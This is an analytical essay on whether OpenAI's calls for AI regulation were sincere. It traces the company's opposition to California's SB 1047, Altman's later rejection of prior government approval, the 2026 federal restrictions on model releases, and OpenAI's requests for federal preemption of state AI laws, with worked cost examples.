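Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former employees, responded on August 23 in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition. They had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and OpenAI had pressed them to give up the right to criticize it or lose millions of dollars in vested equity. They recalled that Altman had once said OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", and pointed out that the company had already accepted most of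 the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The main difference was that SB 1047 would have made companies show the public that they were keeping their promises.

They also dismissed the threat of an exodus. OpenAI had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left. SB 1047 would also have applied to any company doing business in California, so moving to Texas would not have helped. A company could still have withheld a model from Californians, as Representative Zoe Lofgren had warned, but it would have given up a very large market.

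If OpenAI's 2023 requests for regulation were sincere, it should have offered an alternative about as demanding as what it had requested. In its letter, OpenAI named several federal bills it supported. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal testing body. Another would have expanded access to research resources, and a third would have funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model, hire an auditor or pay for harm, which counts against the view that its requests were sincere.

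The argument for regulating AI federally also appealed to people outside the companies. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that AI regulation should be national or ideally global, though he saw little prospect of Congress passing any.

The timing fits the opportunist reading quite well. By August 21 Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had both come out against the bill, and OpenAI cited them at length. OpenAI could join an opposition that respectable Democrats already led. Opposing the bill still risked some public disapproval. Astral Codex Ten reported a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favored SB 1047 by 62 percent to 25.

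### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the final version by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He objected instead to the bill's design. By covering only the largest models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. It also did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and it imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them. This second objection resembled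 an industry argument reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), that the law should address harmful uses and not model development. Newsom also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so concern about competitiveness may have influenced him too.

Alexander, who supported the bill, doubted that anyone believed the argument about small models, because critics had spent months demanding guarantees that the bill would leave small developers alone. He suspected that Newsom was obliging wealthy political allies but offered no direct evidence. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The industry pressed Newsom to veto the bill, but nobody has shown that this changed his mind, so the veto does not clearly count as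 capture in Wei and colleagues' sense.

### Whether the opposition refutes the moat reading

Almost from the start, opponents said SB 1047 would shield large AI companies from competition. While the bill was still in committee, Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator were portraying it as a scheme by the market leaders. No large technology company publicly supported the bill at the time, and both investors owned stakes in OpenAI. The Heritage Foundation's *California’s Gift to Big Tech* (2024) predicted "insurmountable barriers to entry". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, quoted an organization that called the bill "a play for regulatory capture" by large companies with closed models.

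After the veto, Alexander wrote that the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta had proved such critics "exactly wrong". He argued, roughly, that because the bill bound only rich developers, a company that wanted protection from poorer competitors would have welcomed it. OpenAI fought it, so in his view OpenAI was not looking for that kind of protection.

OpenAI's opposition is a convincing answer to the claim that SB 1047 was its own scheme. There is no evidence that the company opposed the bill in public but wanted it in private, and the private lobbying that Wei and colleagues heard about tended to be against regulation.

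The argument is much weaker against the claim that OpenAI's 2023 request was an attempt to build a moat, because its first two premises conflict. If SB 1047 bound only rich developers, it exempted the startups and volunteer projects that a moat is supposed to keep out, so a company seeking a moat had little reason to want it. Alexander had written, before OpenAI took a position, that this was not a "create a moat for OpenAI" bill. If he was right, OpenAI's opposition to the bill is little evidence of whether it had wanted a moat in 2023. The inference works better for people who accepted Heritage's description of the bill, since they believed it would have benefited OpenAI.

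Commentators disagreed about how the bill would affect small competitors. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune's *Godmother of AI says California's AI bill will harm US ecosystem* (2024) that it would hurt universities and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Andrew Ng wrote in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that teams without revenue could not pay for the lobbyists, auditors and lawyers they would need. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that Li had not made clear that many of the requirements applied only to models with very high training costs.

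The final text supports Marcus. A startup that trained its own model for less than $100 million had no duties as a developer, and the threshold was unlikely to reach such companies as the technology improved. If training costs fell as fast as Ball expected, a competitor could match a $500 million model a year later for about $50 million and be exempt, while the company that built the original had to comply. That would tend to burden a market leader rather than protect it from competition. A later legislature could have lowered the dollar amounts, however, and Ball thought the bill was preparing the way for more regulation.

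The critics had a better case on open-weight models. The bill required developers to take reasonable care over "derivatives" of their models, which included versions that other people had modified cheaply. Lemley said that companies releasing their code as open source could not possibly track every change. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported the fear that the added liability would stop companies like Meta from releasing weights, which would hurt startups that cannot afford to train their own models. Many of those startups would then have to buy access from a company like OpenAI. A law that exempts every small firm can therefore still protect a large one if it cuts off the free models that small firms build on.

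Commentators disagree about how likely this was. Marcus and Accountable AI's *SB 1047* both pointed out that the duty to be able to shut a model down did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Under the August amendments, a developer was not responsible for a harm that its model had not caused or materially enabled. Alexander offered to bet that Meta would not stop releasing open models in the near term. But the bill kept the duty of care over derivatives, which would have become harder to meet as open models became more capable, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

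SB 1047 would probably have required more adjustment from Meta than from OpenAI. Alexander observed that all the big companies except Meta already ran safety tests close to what the bill required. Such a bill suits the modest version of the moat strategy that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, so OpenAI's opposition to it is the best evidence in this episode against the view that the company wanted regulation as a moat.

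Lovely attributes the opposition to liability. He conceded that licensing might favor established companies but argued that "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". A license has a fairly predictable cost and its holder can cite it after an accident, whereas liability has no obvious upper limit and is likely to fall most heavily on the company with the most users. Lovely's "no firm" is too sweeping, because Anthropic had proposed that a developer should share liability if a substandard safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Still, a company could, without contradicting itself, ask for licenses to keep competitors out and then fight a bill that relied on lawsuits.

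OpenAI could also have feared what would come next. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson could explain technology leaders' opposition only as fear of a slippery slope, in which the precedent worried them and the bill's contents hardly mattered (Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*). The law professor Lawrence Lessig, writing in The Nation (2024), thought the fight had more to do with an industry's usual resistance to regulation than with "corporate capture". Peltzman's history of American business would also lead one to expect such resistance. These motives would have applied regardless of what OpenAI had hoped to gain from licenses in 2023.

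Investors apparently did not expect SB 1047 to do Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet or Microsoft much harm or much good. Alexander noted that the four companies' shares rose by about 0.5 percent on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance the day before, so the veto should have moved prices by about a third of the bill's expected effect. This is a crude measure, though, because the four companies are large and diversified, and neither OpenAI nor the startups had publicly traded shares.

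### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows when a company seeking protection from competitors would have wanted SB 1047. Suppose a large developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model. Alexander guessed that safety testing adds less than 1 percent to the cost of such a model. If the developer budgets $2 million a year for testing and another $3 million for audits, lawyers and reports, its fixed compliance cost is $5 million a year.

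Suppose also that the bill adds one chance in a thousand each year that a court will make the developer pay for a disaster when existing law would not. The developer would then owe the damages plus a penalty of up to $20 million, or 10 percent of its computing cost. If the damages are $500 million and the penalty is the maximum, the expected liability is $520 million ÷ 1,000, or $520,000 a year.

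A startup below the threshold pays nothing. But suppose twenty startups build their products on a free open-weight model, and the large developer would make $2.5 million a year in profit from each startup if they had to buy access instead. The developer gains $50 million a year if the bill causes the open model's maker to stop releasing it, and nothing otherwise. The developer breaks even if the probability that the bill has this effect equals the developer's total cost divided by $50 million.

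| Damages if the developer is liable | Expected liability per year | Total cost to the developer per year | Direct cost to a startup below the threshold | Chance of losing the open model at which the developer breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0.52 million | $5.52 million | $0 | 11% |
| $10 billion | $10.02 million | $15.02 million | $0 | 30% |
| $50 billion | $50.02 million | $55.02 million | $0 | None (the cost exceeds the possible gain) |

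In the first row, the fixed cost matters most, and a modest chance of losing the open model is enough to make the bill profitable for the large developer. In the last row, Lovely is right, and no plausible effect on competitors makes up for the liability. A flat license fee would instead burden the startups directly and add no liability.

A company that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors, reading SB 1047 in August 2024, would probably have thought the bill fairly unlikely to eliminate open models, at least for the next few years. It also could not have ruled out damages in the billions. Given those estimates, it would have opposed the bill. This makes 0.6 a more reasonable estimate than 0.2 of the chance that such a company would have opposed SB 1047, so OpenAI's opposition leaves the view that it wanted this protection about as probable as before.

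## Altman's rejection of government approval before release

Seven months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval of AI systems would be "disastrous". He was answering a leading question, and though the remark sounds like a plain reversal of his 2023 request for licenses, his less famous answers that day show more clearly what he had given up.

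### The exchange with Senator Cruz

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", alongside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of two companies that supply computing for AI, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by attacking European regulation. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman stressed the need for more chips, energy and data centers, and did not propose a license, agency, audit or required test.

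*Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) transcribes the questioning in which Altman gave his views on regulation. Senator Maria Cantwell asked for a yes or no answer on whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. "I don't think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes. When Cruz asked how America could stay ahead of China, Altman's list included "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

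Cruz then told the witnesses that "standards" is often a code word for regulation. He said SB 1047 would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration" and had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but both houses had passed it by wide margins before the veto, and it did not require anyone to approve a model. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

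The phrases "prior approval" and "heavy-handed" were Cruz's, and few witnesses would have endorsed anything described as "heavy-handed". Altman's explanation was mostly about other things. He said that AI developers need computing power, algorithms and data, and that people would buy someone else's products if American rules held any of these back. He was also "nervous about standards being set too early". He wanted the industry to work them out first, and did not mind if a government body then adopted them.

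Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval either. He asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but added that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" of rules that go too far. This explains little about why he changed his mind. If experience did change it, the most likely example is one he gave when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said that "not available in the EU" had become a kind of in-joke in OpenAI's product announcements, because of the long process there before a model can go out.

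### How far he had moved

| Altman's position in 2023 | His position in May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| An agency should license the most capable AI efforts and be able to revoke the license | He did not mention licenses, and no senator asked about licensing companies | Dropped without explanation |
| A model should have to pass specific safety tests before deployment | Prior approval would be "disastrous", and early standards are a danger | Reversed if an official decides who passes; otherwise much weaker |
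| Independent experts should audit developers | External testing is "very important", in reply to a question about voluntary evaluations | From required to voluntary |
| The burden should fall on the most capable systems | Regulation should depend on risk | Little change |
| The government should regulate AI | Self-regulation is not enough, but rules can easily go too far | Same principle, less enthusiasm |

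Altman's rejection of prior approval in 2025 is compatible with the licensing he asked for in 2023, since a licensed company need not seek approval for each model. It is harder to reconcile with the tests he proposed in 2023, because someone must be able to block the release of a model that fails. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other if he meant that an outside auditor, rather than an official, would have this power, but he had never said so.

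His answers about standards are harder to defend. In 2023 he had asked for safety standards and tests to go with them, but two years later he doubted that the country needed a federal institute to set any. He also could not easily argue that it was too early for licenses. He had told Senator Hirono in 2023 that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, and in his 2025 statement he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term, which would end in less than four years, in January 2029. Someone who had meant the request for licenses would be expected to press it harder as that date approached.

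The word "disastrous" does not by itself contradict Altman's 2023 request, but the testimony as a whole was a reversal, because it included none of the three binding measures he had proposed that year. The setting supports the opportunist reading, since he had endorsed licenses before worried senators and now rejected approval before a chairman who loathed it. Under the shaping reading, he would resist approval once it became a real proposal, but according to Schatz nobody on the committee was proposing it.

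### Testing without a veto

By June 2026 there were real proposals for regulation, and Altman spent a week in Washington urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before release and to spend more on testing at the Commerce Department. According to Stanciuc, who cited unnamed people familiar with Altman's message, Altman wanted the department to hire scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He met the House speaker, Mike Johnson, who called the conversation productive and said they had discussed a "light touch" framework.

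This position was friendlier to government than the one he took in 2025. Altman now wanted the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to have much more expertise in judging models. But a government tester who finds a dangerous flaw can only warn the company and the public unless the law gives someone the power to stop the release.

The proposal fits the shaping reading well, since it offered Congress a lighter alternative just as stricter rules became plausible. It also counts slightly against the opportunist reading, because Altman kept the view he had expressed to Cruz even after the political climate turned toward more control of AI.

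### What delay costs a leading developer

The theory that OpenAI wants regulation to keep competitors out does not easily explain why it would oppose prior approval. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, offered an explanation in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. He wrote that frontier models are enormously expensive to train and that developers recover a significant fraction of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week spent waiting for approval therefore shortens a model's most profitable period. Ball disclosed in the essay that he was about to join OpenAI.

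His argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out how long competitors have to wait. To see why the wait matters, suppose a leading model earns $400 million a month in profit until a competitor matches it, and $100 million a month afterward. The competitor's model is ready six months after the leader's. The leader's model becomes obsolete twelve months after it is ready, however late it goes on sale. Without an approval rule, the leader earns 6 × $400 million + 6 × $100 million, or $3 billion.

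Now suppose the leader waits *L* months for approval and the competitor waits *C* months. The leader has the market to itself for 6 + *C* − *L* months and then shares it for 6 − *C* months. In millions of dollars:

leader's profit = 400 × (6 + *C* − *L*) + 100 × (6 − *C*) = 3,000 + 300*C* − 400*L*

| Situation | Leader's wait | Competitor's wait | Leader's profit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval rule | 0 months | 0 months | $3.0 billion | None |
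| The rule does not cover the competitor | 1 month | 0 months | $2.6 billion | −13% |
| Both wait equally long | 1 month | 1 month | $2.9 billion | −3% |
| The leader's model is the first of its kind and takes longer to review | 3 months | 1 month | $2.1 billion | −30% |
| The competitor is a newcomer that struggles with the process | 1 month | 4 months | $3.8 billion | +27% |

If all developers wait equally long, the leader loses little, because its head start begins later but lasts just as long. The leader loses more when competitors avoid the delay, as Chinese developers might, or when regulators take longest to review the first model with a new capability. On these numbers, the leader gains from the rule if the competitor's wait is more than a third longer than its own.

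A company that wanted protection from competitors would therefore have to guess who would wait longest for approval. In 2026, officials were still inventing the process and the leading companies would go through it first, so a leading company could easily have expected to wait longer than the companies behind it. That makes Altman's opposition to approval fairly weak evidence against the view that his 2023 request was meant to protect OpenAI from competitors.

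Ball also objected to approving models one at a time for reasons unrelated to anyone's profits. Developers produce many models, and future ones may change weekly or even continuously as they learn. Companies also use powerful models internally before releasing them, and a rule requiring approval for public release would not cover that use. He preferred to regulate the developer as a whole, through private auditors certified by the government. In one version, the largest developers would need an auditor's certificate to operate, which would be close to the license Altman had requested in 2023. A critic of prior approval can therefore still support a demanding rule, though Altman did not propose one in 2025.

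### Whether approval hurts entrants more

A leading AI company can lose the most money from a delay and still be in less danger than a startup. A startup that has $120 million and spends $30 million a month runs out of money after four months without a product. OpenAI could lose several times as much and survive. Gans made this objection to licenses in 2023, and it is stronger against approvals because a developer needs a new approval for every model.

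Large companies can also reach officials more easily. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries, over GPT-5.6, OpenAI's new family of models. Few startups could expect such access. It matters most when the criteria for approval are unwritten, and Ball believed that in June 2026 even the administration did not know what a company had to do to win approval.

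Many entrants, however, would never need approval. A rule that covers only the most capable models delays the leaders while smaller developers, like the uncovered competitor in the example, remain free to sell. Ball warned in 2025 that falling costs could end that exemption unless officials kept raising the threshold.

### The events of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to control the release of individual models without a new law from Congress. This created a partial natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher imposed the treatment on some companies.

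The events behind Altman's rejection began on June 2, when President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they released such a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. The public could wait longer still. The order also ruled out any reading that authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

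Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate legal power, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The administration feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It then lifted the controls, and Fable was back on sale by July 1.

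On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, initially to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and expected to stagger the release, but not to need the government's approval for each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) put it more gently, saying the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. It added that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration then cleared a general release, which followed on July 9.

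OpenAI called its own case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Adam Conner disputed this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argued that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it, even though no single step amounted to licensing. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covered and who had been able to read it.

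A contributor to Just Security, another legal publication, had argued that courts would quickly block a permit system that lacked a basis in statute. That may be legally correct, but it gave the companies little practical protection, because a court case takes time and a developer with a few profitable months ahead of it has good reason to negotiate instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within days of the ban.

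Conner called this "de facto licensing", and Timothy B. Lee used much the same words in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). But the government decided about one model at a time, and neither company needed a general permit to operate, so the system was closer to prior approval, which Altman had called disastrous. It also had no published criteria, deadlines or appeals, all of which Congress could build into a licensing law. OpenAI's dislike of the system is therefore weak evidence of how the company would have received the licensing agency that Altman described in 2023.

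### Who gained and who lost

Anthropic lost the most. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* counted three days of access to the new flagship before the suspension and nineteen days without it. The lost sales are hard to estimate. Anthropic had stated annualized revenue of $47 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), or about $2.4 billion over nineteen days, but its older models remained on sale, so it kept most of that revenue. If the two suspended models would have brought in a tenth of revenue, the company lost roughly $240 million.

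Investors were not very alarmed. Futures tied to the price of Anthropic's shares, which did not yet trade publicly, fell by about 4 percent at the news and recovered within days, Oninvest reported. A forecaster at FutureSearch kept a median valuation of about $1.1 trillion throughout, but lowered the pessimistic case to about $627 billion after the ban and raised it to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls. Investors may have thought Anthropic could withstand a delay of a few weeks, or expected the delay to end soon. Either way, the episode gives little support to the idea that a short wait is ruinous for a leading developer.

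OpenAI lost thirteen days of general sales, although it could still sell to approved partners. It may have benefited between June 12 and June 26, when its strongest American competitor had no flagship on the market and the government had not yet restricted GPT-5.6. Altman nevertheless announced the limited launch as "bad news" and, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model".

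The companies the government approved as early users gained a temporary advantage over their competitors. Chinese developers may also have gained. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. This is the situation in the second row of the example, where the leader waits and its competitor does not.

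None of the developers whose models the government held back was a startup, so these events don't show whether requiring approval hurts new companies more than established ones. They do show that size doesn't guarantee good treatment. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, fared worse than OpenAI, though it had also been fighting the Defense Department since February, after refusing to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Conner worried that a president could hold back one company's model and clear a favored competitor's. Under such a process, a newcomer with political connections might do better than an established company without them.

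Both developers responded by cooperating and asking for clearer rules. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and proposed that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies agree on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures. Unlike Altman, it accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, provided that a statute set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

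Some people in the industry began to miss the kind of regulation they had expected under President Biden, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Ball compared them to cryptocurrency companies in the early 2020s, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear rules to unpredictable ones after the Biden administration used its power against them. From the summer of 2026, then, OpenAI had a commercial reason to want binding rules even if it had never wanted them as protection from competitors, because the alternative was now an official's private decision about each model.

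## Requests for federal law to override state AI laws

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state regulation. The request was part of a fifteen-page submission to the White House science office, which had invited suggestions for a national AI plan. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI had argued that frontier models were a federal responsibility, but the federal program it now proposed was voluntary.

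### What OpenAI asked for

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, submitted the proposal, under which AI companies would work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", giving officials access to their models and sharing what they had learned. The Commerce Department would provide a single "front door" to the rest of the government, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. In exchange, companies would get "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" that state legislators introduced that year.

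Participating companies would also receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane's only example of such a regulation was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. In an interview published by Insurance Journal, he said part of the incentive for sharing models should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than federal oversight.

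It is unclear how much relief from state laws OpenAI wanted. The 781 bills covered subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased software, but the liability protections would have applied only to laws on the security of frontier models. If OpenAI wanted only those protections, states could still have regulated how employers use AI in hiring, and a company that stayed out of the program would have received no protection. By joining, OpenAI would have gained protection from state law largely for something it already did, because in August 2024 it had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test its models before release.

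Nguyen (2025), in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, pointed out that OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the state laws. Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told her that the preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit", though he had criticized SB 1047 and might have been expected to like the idea. Fortune (2025) also observed that the voluntary framework "would not set rules".

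Under the proposal, federal officials would have coordinated technical standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane wrote that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't". But the program was voluntary, so it could not oblige a company to meet any standard, and Lehane did not explain who would hold developers accountable.

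### Three forms of preemption

The legal scholar Jonathan Nash (2010) used the term "null preemption" for what Nguyen noticed, a case in which the federal government forbids state rules and adopts none of its own. In *Null Preemption*, Nash observed that lawyers usually discuss two other forms of preemption. A federal minimum, or "floor", lets states impose stricter rules, while a federal replacement, or "ceiling", overrides stricter state rules with a federal one.

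His main example was greenhouse gases from cars. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that it had no authority to limit them. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it did, the agency still set no limits and refused to let states set their own.

Each reading of OpenAI's 2023 request for licenses predicts a different attitude to the three forms.

| Reading | Federal minimum | Federal replacement | Bar on state rules with no replacement |
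|---|---|---|---|
| Moat | Useful if the minimum is costly for rivals | Best, if the federal rule is costly for rivals everywhere | Useful only if state laws cost OpenAI more than its rivals |
| Shaping | Unwelcome, because states can go further | Acceptable if weaker than the state laws | Best |
| Opportunist | Acceptable if Congress is set on it | Attractive once Congress wants to regulate | Attractive while the government dislikes regulation |
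| Sincere | Acceptable | Best, if about as demanding as the 2023 request | Unacceptable |

OpenAI's proposal came closest to blocking state laws without replacing them, since a participating company would have been exempt from state laws on frontier models without taking on any federal duty. This counts against the sincere reading. It barely affects the moat reading, because bills like SB 1047 covered only the largest developers. The proposal fits both the shaping and opportunist readings well. Lehane called the proposals "freedom-focused" and addressed them to an administration that had already rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

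OpenAI proposed neither of two safeguards that a company could have requested if it wanted one rule instead of none. Nash suggested that Congress forbid preemption until federal regulators have adopted their own rules. Congress could also write strict rules that take effect automatically if the regulators do nothing, as it did in 1984 when it banned the disposal of waste in landfills unless the EPA issued regulations on when landfills were acceptable.

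### Why industries turn to Congress

Industries were asking for preemption long before AI. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in 1985 that companies start to lobby for federal regulation when states adopt inconsistent rules. Their evidence came from the first important federal laws on air pollution. *Timing and form of federal regulation*, by DeShazo and Jody Freeman, summarizes how the car and soft coal industries sought uniform federal standards to override inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. DeShazo and Freeman called this "defensive preemption".

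Carmakers opposed federal emissions standards until a few states adopted their own in the 1960s. According to Richard Revesz, whom Nash quoted, they then supported federal standards on the condition that these overrode any stricter state ones. But in 1967 Senator George Murphy, a California Republican, proposed a waiver that would let his state set stricter standards, and according to Stanford University, the industry's defenders failed to hold California to the federal standards.

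Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, offered a rival theory that attributed the Clean Air Act to a contest between regions. Older, heavily polluted states were already cleaning up their air, and a federal minimum stopped cleaner, less developed states from luring factories away from them. Local industry and labor therefore supported it alongside environmentalists. Johnston's theory is a reason not to give the carmakers too much credit for the Act, but it fits AI poorly. It predicts that states like California, which regulate first, would want their rules imposed on everyone else. In AI, the push for federal law came largely from companies, and more than 250 state lawmakers opposed federal efforts to override state laws, Fortune (2026) reported.

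If Elliott, Ackerman and Millian are right, OpenAI's interest in federal law is what one would expect of any industry facing hundreds of state bills. That interest reveals little about why Altman asked for licenses in 2023, when the states had barely begun to act. The terms of OpenAI's request are more informative. Carmakers accepted binding federal standards in exchange for escaping stricter state ones, but OpenAI did not offer to accept binding standards in March 2025.

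Nash's view of what industry wants helps to explain the difference. He wrote that national companies want uniform rules above all, but ideally no regulation at all. He thought they had seldom achieved this, partly because removing state protections without replacing them looks improper and may anger the states' citizens. Under an administration hostile to regulation, that goal looks more attainable, so companies have less reason to offer anything in return for overriding state laws.

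Null preemption also undermines the strategy of people who want more regulation. Advocates who fail in Congress often go to the states, expecting that industry will then ask for a federal law and have to accept some regulation in it. Nathan Calvin, whose organization Encode had sponsored several state AI safety bills, told Bellan and Zeff (2025), in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*, that he would be excited by strong federal safety legislation that preempted state laws. But he said that a ban on state regulation with no federal rules to replace it "takes away all leverage" to get companies to negotiate.

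### The case for one rule

The practical argument for preemption is that state laws can impose conflicting duties. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who specializes in AI, warned in *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that companies could face fifty different safety standards, each requiring separate reports to a separate agency. He also objected that California, where most of the leading developers are based, could in effect set national policy.

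Another argument for overriding state laws is constitutional. In his testimony for the hearing “AI at a Crossroads,” Adam Thierer reminded Congress that the Constitution gives it the lead role in protecting commerce between states, and urged it to stop "parochial AI mandates" from reaching beyond the states that adopt them. This argument is stronger for AI models than for many other products, because a developer cannot easily train a different frontier model for each state, whereas a carmaker can sell a different car in California.

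OpenAI has added arguments about China and small companies. Lehane wrote in 2025 that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and OpenAI told Governor Newsom that Chinese developers would benefit from inconsistent American rules. It has also warned that differing state laws divert money and staff from safety work, especially at startups. That is a fair objection to broad laws on the use of AI, which can apply to businesses of any size, but a much weaker one to laws like SB 1047.

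Nash cited four criteria, developed by the law professor William Buzbee, for deciding when federal preemption makes sense. The case is stronger if the rule concerns a product rather than a local hazard, if regulators need large-scale research, if the problem is national, and if several governments acting at once are likely to regulate too much. Frontier models meet the first three fairly clearly. People disagree about the fourth, because the danger may instead be that a single government does nothing or falls under industry's influence, in which case it helps if others can act. Nash added that these criteria assume somebody should regulate, so they can help to choose between a state rule and a federal one but cannot justify having neither.

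He also compared costs and benefits. Two of his comparisons combine into one test, under which a state law is worth keeping if

benefits of the law + value of letting states experiment > costs within the state + costs to other states

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state safety law prevents $60 million of harm a year and costs $80 million. A federal official who looked only at those figures would override it. If the country also learns something worth $30 million from the state's experiment, the benefits rise to $90 million and the law should stay. If complying with the law also costs people in other states $20 million, the costs rise to $100 million and the law should be overridden. But benefits cross state lines too, as Johnston noted of pollution control. If a safer model prevents $40 million of harm elsewhere, the benefits rise to $130 million and the law should stay.

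Costs to other states can justify replacing a state law with a federal one. Supporters of blocking state laws without a federal replacement must also show that the costs of a federal rule would exceed its benefits. Those costs and benefits are very hard to estimate for frontier AI, where the main benefit of regulation is a lower chance of catastrophe.

### The case that preemption is capture

Critics of preemption replied that the patchwork was mostly hypothetical. Bellan and Zeff found that most state AI laws dealt with specific harms such as deepfakes, fraud and discrimination, and that many overlapped. Eight states, for instance, had adopted rules against deceptive AI-generated media in elections. The reporters asked Lehane and others at OpenAI to name a state law that had hindered the company's ability to release models, but their article includes no example. Schneier wrote in *Against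 the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that the complaint about differing state rules "rings hollow". In 2026, Fortune published the argument that a few states were likely to set a standard that the rest would follow.

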